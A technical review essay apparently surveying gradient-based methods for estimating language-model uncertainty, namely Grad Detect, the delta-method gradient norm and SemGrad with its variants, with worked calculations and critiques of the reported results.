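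Asking for all the answers to a question, instead of one, might turn distinct answers into paraphrases. *MAQA* (2024) tests uncertainty scores on questions that clearly ask for several answers, and finds that models tend to list different answers in a single reply. Grouping would merge "Lyon and Nice" with "Nice and Lyon", because they imply each other, whereas it would keep "Lyon" and "Nice" apart. This could work for a short, complete list, such as the three components of the fire triangle, but not for French cities, because two correct but incomplete lists can name different cities.

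### Scoring a fixed probe

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) puts either "Sure" or "Unfortunately" after the question and computes the gradient of the loss on that probe. The calculation does not use the answer the model writes. "Sure" is not meant to be the correct reply, so the method does not have to assume that any particular answer is the only right one.

The gradient for "Sure" has no obvious meaning by itself, so the method compares it with gradients from questions whose outcomes are known. It works as follows:

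1. The model answers a set of questions, and another language model labels each reply as correct, incorrect or not an answer by comparing it with a reference.
2. For each question and probe, the program computes the gradient separately for every layer. It uses only one weight matrix per layer, the one that produces the output of the layer's feed-forward network.
3. Averaging these gradients over all questions with the same outcome gives a reference gradient for each outcome, layer and probe.
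4. For a new question, the program measures how closely the gradient g in each layer points in the same direction as each reference gradient r, using cosine similarity, g · r / (‖g‖ ‖r‖).
5. A small transformer, trained on labelled examples, reads the similarities from all the layers and predicts the outcome.

Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It discards the gradient's length, which the scores in the earlier sections rely on. A model with 36 layers has 108 similarities, one for each combination of layer and outcome, instead of a single norm. The classifier learns how to combine them during training, so no formula fixes in advance which direction indicates ignorance.

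Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. The models answered by greedy decoding, and the researchers balanced the two outcomes so that guessing between them at random would be right half the time.

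The classifier distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 71% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model and question set. It predicted whether the model would answer at all with 94% to 99% accuracy. The second task is less useful for catching errors, since a user can see that a model has declined to answer.

The table gives the range of AUROC values over the eleven models for correct and incorrect answers on TriviaQA.

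| Method | Trained on labelled answers? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | No | 0.73–0.79 |
| Classifier on last-layer activations | Yes | 0.69–0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | No | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | Yes | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Yes | 0.81–0.86 |

Kamat and colleagues say Grad Detect is 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy, but their detailed results show a lead of only 3 to 6 points. Some of this lead may come from the labelled examples, which semantic entropy does not use. The activation classifier is a fairer comparison in this respect, and Grad Detect beats it by at least 0.09 in AUROC for every model. But the classifier used only the last layer, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of gradients from the benefit of combining layers.

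Kamat and colleagues describe splitting the labelled questions evenly into two sets, one for the reference gradients and one for training the classifier. This leaves no third set for testing, so it is unclear which questions the accuracy figures refer to.

### What the layers and probes reveal

The researchers repeated the TriviaQA test with gradients from only some of the layers. Using only the last five layers reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and they conclude that these layers contain over 97% of the useful signal. But using only the first five reduced accuracy by only about 2.2 points, so by the same reasoning those layers would contain about 97% of the signal too. Different parts of the network seem to provide much the same information. In Wang and Ji's image experiments, later layers were clearly more useful, but they measured gradient lengths instead of directions.

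The choice of probe also mattered little. Twelve combinations of probes and reference outcomes had accuracies within two percentage points of each other. This suggests that the signal comes mainly from the question rather than from the meaning of "Sure" or "Unfortunately". The classifier may partly be recognising types of question that the model often gets wrong, such as those about obscure people. That would be useful, but a classifier given only the text of the question might do it just as well. Comparing the two would show how much the gradients contribute.

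Since the score depends only on the question, a program can compute it before the model writes anything, and the length of the answer cannot affect it. However, every answer to the same question gets the same score. If a model samples "Paris" nine times and "Rome" once, Grad Detect cannot distinguish the wrong reply from the right ones. The experiments did not expose this problem because they used greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per question.

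Kamat and colleagues report that the method takes 92 milliseconds per question for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 45 for an ordinary forward pass and 450 for semantic entropy. Using only the last five layers reduces the time to 68 milliseconds. Preparing the method seems to be much slower, since they state that processing 1,000 questions takes two to four hours, or 7 to 14 seconds per question.

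The method's main drawback is that it needs labelled data. Someone has to collect questions with reference answers, have the model answer them and judge the replies before the method can score anything. The reference gradients have one entry for each weight, so they would have to be recomputed for a model of a different size, and probably for a retrained version of the same model.

It is also uncertain whether labels from one set of questions would be enough for another. Kamat and colleagues argue that the method generalises because its accuracy was similar on all four question sets, with SciQ about two points lower. Similar accuracy shows that the method works on each set, but testing transfer would require building the references and training the classifier on one set, such as trivia, and then scoring another, such as science questions. *Semantic Uncertainty* cites earlier evidence that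 predictors trained on labelled answers become unreliable when the questions change.

Questions with several valid answers would be a particularly hard test of transfer. Most questions in the four sets have one correct answer, so the "correct" reference gradient mainly describes questions on which the model has settled on a single reply. A question such as "Name a city in France" might produce a gradient closer to the "incorrect" reference, even if the model can correctly name dozens of cities. Adding such questions to the labelled data might teach the classifier to distinguish them from questions the model gets wrong, if the gradient directions differ between the two.

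## Keeping parameter gradients: the squared norm of the mean token probability

Scores based on the log-probability measure how much a training step would change the weights. Grünefeld and colleagues instead ask how precisely the training data determined the weights. If many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well but assign very different probabilities to the same answer, the model's epistemic uncertainty about that answer is high. Their method estimates the spread in these probabilities from a single gradient, without sampling other answers or running other models.

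### The delta method

The delta method is a standard way to calculate how uncertainty about one quantity carries over to another that depends on it. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) applies it to neural networks. The paper illustrates the method with a yearly survival rate θ, which predicts a ten-year survival rate of θ¹⁰. If the estimate of θ is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimated ten-year rate is 0.35. The derivative of θ¹⁰ at 0.9 is 3.87, so small errors in θ grow by about that factor, and the ten-year rate has a standard deviation of about 0.08.

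In a network, θ stands for all the weights. Near the trained weights θ*, a first-order expansion gives the probability of an answer as

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*), where g = ∇p(θ*)

Only the last term varies with θ, so the variance of the probability is

Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual weights, and the other entries describe how the errors in each pair of weights vary together. Grünefeld and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this variance.

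For a model with a billion weights, Σ would have 10¹⁸ entries, so the method replaces it with σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. This treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others, and the variance becomes σ²‖g‖². The constant σ² is unknown but the same for all of a model's answers, so leaving it out does not change their ranking. The score is therefore ‖g‖², the squared norm of the gradient of the probability.

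Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the score contains an extra factor of p² compared with the squared gradient of the log-probability. In the last layer it is

‖g‖² = p_y² (1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k²) ‖h‖²

### The aleatoric term and whole answers

For aleatoric uncertainty, Grünefeld and colleagues treat the choice of a token as a yes-or-no event with probability p and use its variance, p(1 − p), which can be computed from the forward pass alone. The variance is zero when the model is certain and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

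The term slightly overstates the quantity it is meant to estimate. If μ is the average of p over all plausible settings of the weights, then

average of p(1 − p) = μ(1 − μ) − Var(p)

The left-hand side is the aleatoric part. Grünefeld and colleagues assume that the trained model's probability equals μ, in which case p(1 − p) is the total uncertainty, aleatoric plus epistemic. The difference between this total and the aleatoric part is small if the data determine the weights well.

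For an answer of T tokens, they apply both formulas to the mean token probability:

p̄ = (1/T) Σ_t p_t, epistemic = ‖∇p̄‖², aleatoric = p̄(1 − p̄)

One backward pass computes the gradient, which includes the cross-terms between tokens and depends on the length of the answer. It also gives little weight to tokens that the model considered unlikely. When there are only two possible tokens, the epistemic score for one of them in the last layer is

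2 [p(1 − p)]² ‖h‖²

The squared gradient norm of a token's probability is the same at probability 0.1 as at 0.9. A token sampled at probability 0.01 therefore scores only 0.0002‖h‖², as if the model were almost certain of it, whereas the squared gradient norm of its log-probability is 1.96‖h‖². Greedy decoding avoids most such cases.

In the two-token case, the epistemic score is also 2‖h‖² times the square of the aleatoric term. Any information in the score that is independent of the aleatoric term must therefore come from the activations or the earlier layers.

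### The case for the identity

The usual estimates of Σ use the curvature of the training loss. Where the loss rises steeply as the weights change, the data determine the weights precisely and their variance is low, so Σ is roughly the inverse of the curvature matrix. Calculating that matrix requires the training data, which language model developers rarely release. Other text could replace it, but Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this can be worse than using no data.

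To demonstrate the problem, they trained a classifier with 1,185 weights on three two-dimensional patterns. The patterns were symmetric, so uncertainty should have been about equal in the top and bottom halves. They then estimated the covariance from only one half of the data. For a pattern of concentric rings, the ratio of average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half was 0.05 with the estimate from the top and 19 with the estimate from the bottom. With the identity matrix in place of the covariance, the ratio was 1.06. The identity's advantage was less clear for a pattern in which opposite corners belong to the same class, where it gave a ratio of 1.45 and the two covariance estimates gave 0.62 and 4.39.

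In a more realistic test, Grünefeld and colleagues used the 20 Newsgroups dataset to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to identify which of 20 online discussion groups a post came from. They calculated the uncertainty of the model's last layer, and used a covariance estimated from posts on all topics as the reference. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the posts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

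| Covariance | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Representative sample of posts | 0.984 |
| Identity | 0.979 |
| Science posts only | 0.962 |
| Recreation posts only | 0.946 |
| Computer posts only | 0.928 |
| Politics and religion posts only | 0.920 |

The identity did better than any single topic and almost as well as a representative sample. Mixtures of three topics were less predictable. On a measure of how unevenly the errors fell across topics (lower is better), two of the four mixtures scored 0.17 and 0.19, slightly better than the identity's 0.21, and the other two scored 0.35 and 0.54.

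The test may favour the identity. The last layer has 15,380 weights, but each proxy estimate used only 200 posts, which can provide information about at most 200 directions in weight space. In all other directions, the estimate is the starting assumption, a multiple of the identity. The reference pools more posts but probably has the same limitation. The test also does not cover questions with several correct answers, because each post belongs to just one group.

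### Curvature in large models

Their other main argument is that the identity should become more accurate as models grow. In large networks, the loss curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest. This makes inverting the curvature matrix H numerically unstable, so researchers usually add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. The damped inverse is then close to 1/λ in all the flat directions.

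Grünefeld and colleagues draw support from research on influence functions, which also require the inverse of H and estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ when H has curvature in few directions. They estimate the error as ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature. This error is small compared with 1/λ only if the largest curvature is much smaller than λ, however few directions are curved.

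For example, if λ is 0.1 and the curvature in one direction is 9.9, the damped inverse is 0.1 in that direction and 10 in the flat ones. The identity would overstate the variance in the curved direction by a factor of 100. It is accurate in most directions, but not in the ones that training determined, where the model's knowledge is likely to lie.

These exceptions can be large in practice. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets λ to a tenth of the average curvature over all directions in a layer. Its estimate of H has nonzero curvature in at most as many directions as there are training examples. If the layer has more weights than there are training examples, the average curvature in those directions is more than ten times λ.

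The experimental evidence is also mixed. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of damping with simulated matrices, not the curvature of real language models. They found that influence functions performed about as well without H as with a standard approximation to its inverse, but both often performed badly. When 8% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 2 were harmful, these two methods identified them with accuracies of 0.1% and 0.3%, compared with 97.7% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. Li and colleagues suggest that the similarity to the identity may explain the failure.

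Kwon and colleagues compared several approximations with exact influence values for RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the exact calculation. Their approximation, which uses curvature, tracked the exact values significantly better than the version without curvature. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate approximations of curvature consistently improved influence estimates, though only in small classifiers of handwritten digits.

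A more favourable precedent comes from image classification, where *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) replaced the curvature matrix with the identity matrix and detected unfamiliar images better on three datasets. As in most of the earlier image experiments, the task was to recognise unfamiliar inputs, not to distinguish knowledge from guessing.

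### Two correct answers

Grünefeld and colleagues do not work through a question with several valid answers, but a one-weight model shows what the identity leaves out. Suppose the training data contain n completions of "A city in France is", half of them "Lyon" and half "Nice", and the weight is the logit for "Lyon". The model learns to give each answer a probability of 0.5.

Each example contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25 to the Fisher information, so the variance of the weight is about 1/(0.25n), or 4/n. The derivative of p with respect to the weight is also 0.25. The delta method gives

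Var(p) ≈ 0.25 × (4/n) × 0.25 = 0.25/n

| Training examples | Variance with the estimated covariance | Score with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0625 |

An exact calculation that starts with every probability equally plausible gives variances of 0.019 and 0.00025, so the approximation is reasonable even for ten examples. The epistemic uncertainty falls by a factor of about 100 but the gradient stays the same, so only the shrinking covariance reflects that the model has learned the split.

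Schmitt and colleagues list three theoretically justified choices for Σ, all of which shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the whole training set. Dropping this factor doesn't affect the ranking of one model's answers, because it is the same for all of them. But the identity also ignores differences in variance between questions, which can change the ranking. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each of two questions, and has seen 10 examples of the first and 1,000 of the second. The variances of those weights are 0.4 and 0.004. No single σ² can represent both, so the identity gives the two questions the same score.

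In a real network, questions share weights, and the gradient also depends on the activations and the earlier layers. Grünefeld and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary training tends to reduce the gradients of individual examples. Training might do this even when a question has two correct answers, by making the logits less sensitive to the weights.

A developer may have an alternative to the identity that takes little extra computation. Schmitt and colleagues note that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which can serve as an estimate of the Fisher information. In the two-question example, an ideal record of this kind would give the correct variances, 0.025 and 0.00025. On weather forecasts, their method with a diagonal covariance gave results similar to several separately trained models and used much less computation.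 But someone who downloads only a model's weights does not have Adam's record.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Differentiating the probability instead of its logarithm changes how the score depends on the number of answers. If a model gives each of K answers a probability of 1/K, the last-layer score is

(1/K²)(1 − 1/K) ‖h‖²

The extra factor of 1/K² makes the score rise at first and then fall. The table compares it with the score from the log-probability, both in units of ‖h‖².

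| Equal answers K | Score from log p | Score from p | Aleatoric term p(1 − p) | Error rate if only one answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

When a question has ten correct answers and the model knows them all, the low score is an improvement on the log-probability score, which would wrongly suggest great uncertainty. But the score is equally low when the model is guessing among ten candidates and only one is correct. That guess is wrong nine times out of ten, yet its score is about one-fourteenth of the score for a choice between two correct answers.

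Adding the aleatoric term does not resolve the ambiguity, because it also peaks at two answers and then falls.

### Comparison with sampled models

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial problems small enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC samples many settings of the weights, favouring those that fit the training data, and directly measures how much the predicted probabilities vary across them. It is a much more reliable reference than the delta method, but far too slow for a language model.

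Across six classification problems, the rank correlation between ‖g‖² and the MCMC variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. It was highest for two classes separated by a straight line and lowest for two classes arranged in concentric rings. Replacing the identity with the inverse curvature raised the lowest value only to 0.46, so the identity was not the main source of error there.

The identity did much worse in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. For a curved function and a network with 97 weights, the rank correlation was 0.81 with the identity and 0.97 with the inverse curvature. The curvature varied by a factor of about 15,000 between directions, so some weights were much more uncertain than others.

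Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how a classifier compresses its outputs into probabilities. When one class has nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to zero regardless of the covariance. This helps when each input has one correct label, because most of the uncertainty lies near the boundaries between classes. When an input has several valid answers, the probabilities stay spread out even after the model has learned those answers, so the covariance matters much more.

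To study the effect of size, they trained networks with 12 to about a million weights on the rings. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the smallest network, fell as low as 0.66 at about 17,000 weights, and recovered to 0.87 for the largest. They attribute the recovery to larger networks having more flat directions.

A second series used networks with up to 67 million weights and a reference that needs less computation, fitting a separate bell curve to each weight. The rank correlation stayed between 0.96 and 0.99. The ordinary correlation, which also takes the size of the differences into account, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, returned to 0.79 at about 270,000 weights and then dropped to 0.70 for the largest network. These ordinary correlations do not support Grünefeld and colleagues' description of the trend as steadily improving. Like the identity, the reference ignores dependence between weights,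 which may make agreement easier.

### Predicting wrong answers

The main test on language models used compressed versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and another language model compared their answers with reference answers. For each score, Grünefeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifier for the combined estimate had a small advantage because it received two numbers instead of one.

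One comparison method was P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022). The model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". The researchers found that this self-assessment improved when the model could also see several of its own sampled answers. Grünefeld and colleagues used a version with five alternatives.

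The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy of the sampled strings | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric term | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic score | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both terms combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, the epistemic score was barely better than guessing, and P(True) was clearly the best method. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a false claim as firmly as a true one, so factual errors need not involve uncertainty about the weights. On TruthfulQA, the combined estimate was significantly better than P(True) and the two entropy methods. The researchers attribute this to conflict between popular misconceptions and true answers, which may also mislead the model when it judges its own reply.

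Most of the combined estimate's performance comes from the aleatoric term, which needs no gradient. Adding the epistemic score raised the average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a statistically significant gain, and from 0.60 to 0.61 on TriviaQA, which was not significant. The TruthfulQA gain came from Phi-4, which rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and OLMo, which rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Both Llama models did slightly worse with the epistemic score.

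These results conflict with a common assumption about epistemic uncertainty. For instance, *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes high epistemic uncertainty as a direct sign that a model may be making something up. Its method compares the predictions of several small models with each other and with the large model. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the method detected errors about as well as slower methods that repeatedly alter the large model's weights. But the paper's reference for epistemic uncertainty was three models made by adding random noise to one model, so it did not independently measure how precisely the training data had determined the weights.

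The epistemic score and P(True) were only weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.27. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the two methods capture different information. That may be true, but a score close to random on TriviaQA would also correlate weakly with P(True).

### Speed and transfer between models

The gradient calculation took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on one H100 GPU, not counting the time to generate the answer. P(True) took 3 to 7 seconds and semantic entropy 5 to 11. The gradient calculation was 46 to 107 times as fast as these two methods. Generating the five alternative answers took most of P(True)'s time, so a version without them would be much closer in speed, though probably less accurate.

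The score did not transfer between models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained the classifier on the epistemic scores of three models and tested it on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing each score by the squared norm of the model's weights, to put the models on a common scale, gave 0.46 on both datasets.

Different scales cannot explain this failure, because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, and dividing all of a model's scores by the same number leaves that order unchanged. The division can change only whether the classifier treats a high score as a sign of a wrong answer or of a right one. Consistent with this, it changed only two of the eight figures, from 0.53 to 0.47 and from 0.45 to 0.55, which is what reversing the order would do.

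The direction of the relationship therefore differs between models. For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.63 with a classifier trained on Phi-4's own answers and 0.37 with one trained on the other models. Without labelled answers from the same model, a user would not know whether a high score meant that an answer was more or less likely to be wrong.

Because σ² is unknown, the epistemic and aleatoric values are on different scales, so their ratio does not show which kind of uncertainty is larger. Grünefeld and colleagues leave the estimation of σ² as an open problem. They also warn against relying on the method to judge individual predictions, because the results vary too much between models and between resamples of the data.

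## Differentiating with respect to hidden states that carry the question's meaning

SemGrad differentiates with respect to the model's internal representation of the question instead of its weights. Mingda Li, Rundong Lv and colleagues proposed it in May 2026 in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty*, a paper for ICML. They reason that a confident model should keep the same output distribution when someone rephrases the question, however many valid answers the question has. If the model gives four cities a probability of 0.25 each for "Name a city in France", it should do the same for "Give me the name of a French city".

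The abstract calls SemGrad the first gradient-based uncertainty method for free-form generation, but Grünefeld and colleagues had published their gradient norm for whole answers two months earlier, in March 2026. The two teams may well have worked independently, since ICML submissions usually close in winter. Still, the claim would be more accurate if it covered only hidden-state gradients.

### Testing stability by rephrasing the question

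*ESI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method with the same lead author, tests stability directly, without gradients. It starts from the idea that when people answer a question, its meaning causes the answer. The wording correlates with the answer, because speakers of a language share vocabulary and habits, but has no causal effect on it. A model can learn either connection in training. If it relies on the wording, its output will change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same.

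The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the original question, and the program records the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each position.
2. The program changes the question without changing its meaning. Either a language model paraphrases it, or the program deletes one character from the later part of some of the longer words.
3. The program puts the original answer after the changed question and runs the model once to get the new probabilities. This is quick because the model does not have to write anything.
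4. The program measures how far the probabilities have moved at each token, weights the distances and averages them over the tokens and the changed questions.

The distance in the last step is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

D(p, q) = √(½ Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)²)

If a model gives four French cities a probability of 0.25 each under both wordings, the distance between its two distributions is zero. If another model's probabilities change from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the distance is 0.52. Both models spread their probability over four cities, but only the second model's probabilities depend on the wording.

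The weight of each token is the entropy of its distribution under the original question. Li and colleagues chose it because uninformative words such as "of" usually have low entropy. This weighting can also hide a serious instability. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and, after the rephrasing, gives a different answer 0.99. The distance between the two distributions is 0.89, but the original entropy was only 0.056, so the token contributes 0.050 to the score. A token with four equally likely continuations that shift slightly, to 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, contributes 0.070, more than the complete reversal does.

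In the theoretical argument for ESI, epistemic uncertainty is the average KL divergence between the model's answers to rephrased questions and the true distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so the method compares the model's answers across different wordings. This works if the model's errors change with the wording. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 for every wording of a question about the capital of Australia, the comparison shows no uncertainty.

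The changed questions also have to keep their meaning. Two automatic judges classified over 90% of them as equivalent to the originals. Some of the others may mean something different. A knowledgeable model should then change its answer, which raises its uncertainty score even though it isn't uncertain.

Li and colleagues tested four models on five question sets. Two of the sets, TruthfulQA and AmbigQA (a set of ambiguous questions), represented questions with several correct answers. They report that ESI consistently outperformed six other methods, especially where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. It was three to five times as fast for the same number of samples, and two or three changed versions of a question were enough for good results. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which presents another perturbation method, has the same premise and describes an ideal language model as one that responds similarly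 to equivalent inputs.

### From rephrasing to a gradient

SemGrad replaces the changed questions with a derivative. Let h be a hidden state that represents the question, and let Δh be the change in that state when someone rephrases it. For a small change,

log p(y | h + Δh) − log p(y | h) ≈ ∇_h log p(y | h) · Δh

If the output distribution stays the same, the left-hand side is zero for every answer y. In the French example, it is zero for "Lyon", "Nice" and each of the other cities. This condition is stronger than the one training places on the parameter gradient, which only has to average zero over the correct answers. So if a model has learned several answers, its hidden-state gradient could be small whichever one the program scores.

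The calculation also has a link to the scores for image classifiers. The second-order formula for noise in the weights applies equally to noise in a hidden state. If the noise has the same small standard deviation σ in every direction, then

expected KL divergence ≈ (σ²/2) Σ_y p(y) ‖∇_h log p(y | h)‖²

The right-hand side is ExGrad with the weights replaced by the hidden state. SemGrad uses a different norm and a single answer instead of the sum, so it only roughly indicates this sensitivity.

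### Finding where the model represents the question

A language model computes a hidden state for every token in every layer. A 20-token question in a 32-layer model has 640 hidden states, and most represent something narrower than the meaning of the whole question. The researchers therefore introduced the Semantic Preservation Score (SPS) to identify the hidden states that best capture the question's meaning.

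Papernotes, whose summary is a secondary account of the paper, describes the procedure. GPT, OpenAI's language model, writes several paraphrases of each question in a small development set. For every layer and token position, the program measures how similar the hidden states are among paraphrases of the same question, and how similar they are between different questions. The score is the difference:

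SPS = similarity within paraphrases − similarity across questions

Subtracting the second term excludes states that never change. If a state is the same for every input, its similarity is 1 both within paraphrases and across questions, so its SPS is 0. A state with similarities of 0.95 within paraphrases and 0.60 across questions has an SPS of 0.35.

Each model had one token position with a high SPS on all the question sets. In LLaMA-3.1 it was a formatting marker that opens the header of a turn, in Qwen3 a marker that opens the turn itself, and in Mistral-Nemo the last token of the user's message. A token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so even a formatting marker's hidden state can contain information from the whole question, but only if the marker comes after the question.

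The highest scores were in the deeper half of the layers, while earlier layers mainly represented the words themselves. Since many neighbouring layers scored well, SemGrad uses all the layers from L/2 + 1 to L − 1 in a model with L layers. It leaves out the last layer because later tokens cannot attend to that layer's states, which are used only to predict the next token.

In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the band runs from layer 17 to layer 31. The program joins the 15 states at the chosen position into one list of 61,440 numbers.

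### The SemGrad score

Once the position is known, the calculation needs no paraphrases. The model writes its answer, and the program differentiates the weighted log-probability of that answer with respect to the joined hidden states h:

SemGrad = (1/d) ‖∇_h Σ_t ω_t log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)‖₁

Here d is the number of entries in h, and ω_t is the entropy of the model's distribution at token t. The L1 norm divided by d is the average absolute value of the gradient's entries. As in ESI, the entropy weights reduce the influence of predictable words. The program treats these weights as constants, so the gradient does not include changes in the entropy.

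The entropy weights largely remove the effect of filler words on a summed gradient. Suppose an answer has one choice among four equally likely tokens, and every other token is filler with probability 0.9 and one alternative at 0.1. If the token gradients are uncorrelated and the logits respond equally, 38 filler tokens add as much to the squared norm as the four-way choice without weights, and 682 do with them. An answer with many four-way choices would still have a high score, because SemGrad divides by the size of the hidden state and not by the number of tokens.

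### ParaGrad and HybridGrad

To compare the two kinds of gradient fairly, the researchers built ParaGrad. It has the same entropy weights but differentiates with respect to the matrix that produces the logits. For a one-token answer, the last-layer formula gives its L1 length before any division by the number of entries:

2ω(1 − p_ŷ) ‖h‖₁

In this formula, h is the activation vector that the matrix multiplies. If a model gives each of K answers a probability of 1/K, the entropy is log K, and the score grows quickly with K.

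| Equally likely answers K | Without entropy weight | Entropy weight | ParaGrad, in units of ‖h‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.30 | 4.14 |

Increasing the number of correct answers from two to ten makes the unweighted gradient 1.8 times as long but ParaGrad six times as large. So the weights that suppress filler words worsen the original problem with several correct answers. SemGrad uses the same weights, so its hidden-state gradient has to shrink considerably to compensate.

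HybridGrad mixes the two scores. Its mixing weight depends on the average token entropy of the answer, ω̄:

HybridGrad = (1 − exp(−ω̄)) × SemGrad + exp(−ω̄) × ParaGrad

If the average entropy is 0.1, SemGrad's weight is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 0.10, and ParaGrad's is 0.90. If the average entropy is 1.5, SemGrad's weight rises to 0.78. High entropy is supposed to indicate that a question has several valid answers, and low entropy that it has only one, in which case the parameter gradient matches the training objective and is numerically stable.

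However, entropy can be equally high when a question has several valid answers and when the model does not know the answer. For a one-token answer with K equally likely candidates, SemGrad's weight is 1 − 1/K. The weight is therefore 0.75 both when a model is choosing among four French cities it knows to be valid answers and when it is guessing among four candidates for a question with one correct answer. In the second case, HybridGrad relies mainly on SemGrad, although the researchers trust ParaGrad more for questions with one correct answer.

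The mixing weight also depends on the answer's length. Suppose one token is a choice among four cities and the model is nearly certain of each of the others, with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). SemGrad's weight is 0.44 for a 3-token answer and 0.24 for a 12-token answer. Adding a few words about where Lyon is would therefore shift the mixture towards ParaGrad, even though the question has the same number of answers.

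The two scores also need similar scales. If ParaGrad's values were typically 100 times as large as SemGrad's, ParaGrad would still dominate at an average entropy of 1.5, contributing 22 parts to SemGrad's 0.78.

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to adapt to each question. The method randomly switches off some of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and measures how much the predictions disagree. It can discount disagreement between words with similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping". One version samples several answers and adjusts the size of this discount according to how diverse they are. Whole answers are better than token entropy for judging whether the alternatives differ in meaning, but sampling them takes extra time, which HybridGrad avoids. The answers could also be diverse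 either because the model knows several correct ones or because it is guessing.

### What a small hidden-state gradient can mean

The objections to SemGrad in this part are deductions from its formula and have no experiments behind them. They begin with the output residual, e_y − p, from which both kinds of gradient start. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state, then for a single token

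∇_h log p(y | h) = Jᵀ (e_y − p)

If the model gives four cities equal probability, the residual for "Lyon" is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), no matter how accurate the model is about French geography. This residual remains even if the program differentiates with respect to different variables, such as hidden states.

The factor that multiplies the residual can change. Suppose that increasing one entry of the hidden state raises the logits of all four cities at a rate of 0.2. The corresponding entry of the gradient is 0.75 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0, because the probabilities of the cities stay the same. If only the logit for "Lyon" rises, the entry is 0.15. A hidden-state gradient can therefore vanish when the logits do not change with the state, or when the logits of all the valid answers change at the same rate.

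The last-layer parameter gradient cannot become small in this way. It is the residual multiplied by the activations themselves, so its L1 norm stays at 1.5‖h‖₁ for the four cities, before the entropy weight is applied. Gradients with respect to earlier weight matrices do depend on how the logits respond, but ParaGrad leaves those matrices out. The argument for SemGrad is therefore sound to the extent that its score can be low when a model knows several answers, while ParaGrad's can be low only if the activations are small.

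The SemGrad score may not be low, however, because it measures the full length of the gradient. Stability under rephrasing requires only that the gradient be zero along the directions in which rephrasing moves the hidden state. A good model should be sensitive to changes in other directions. For example, if the state changes so that the question is about Germany instead of France, the probability of "Lyon" should fall sharply.

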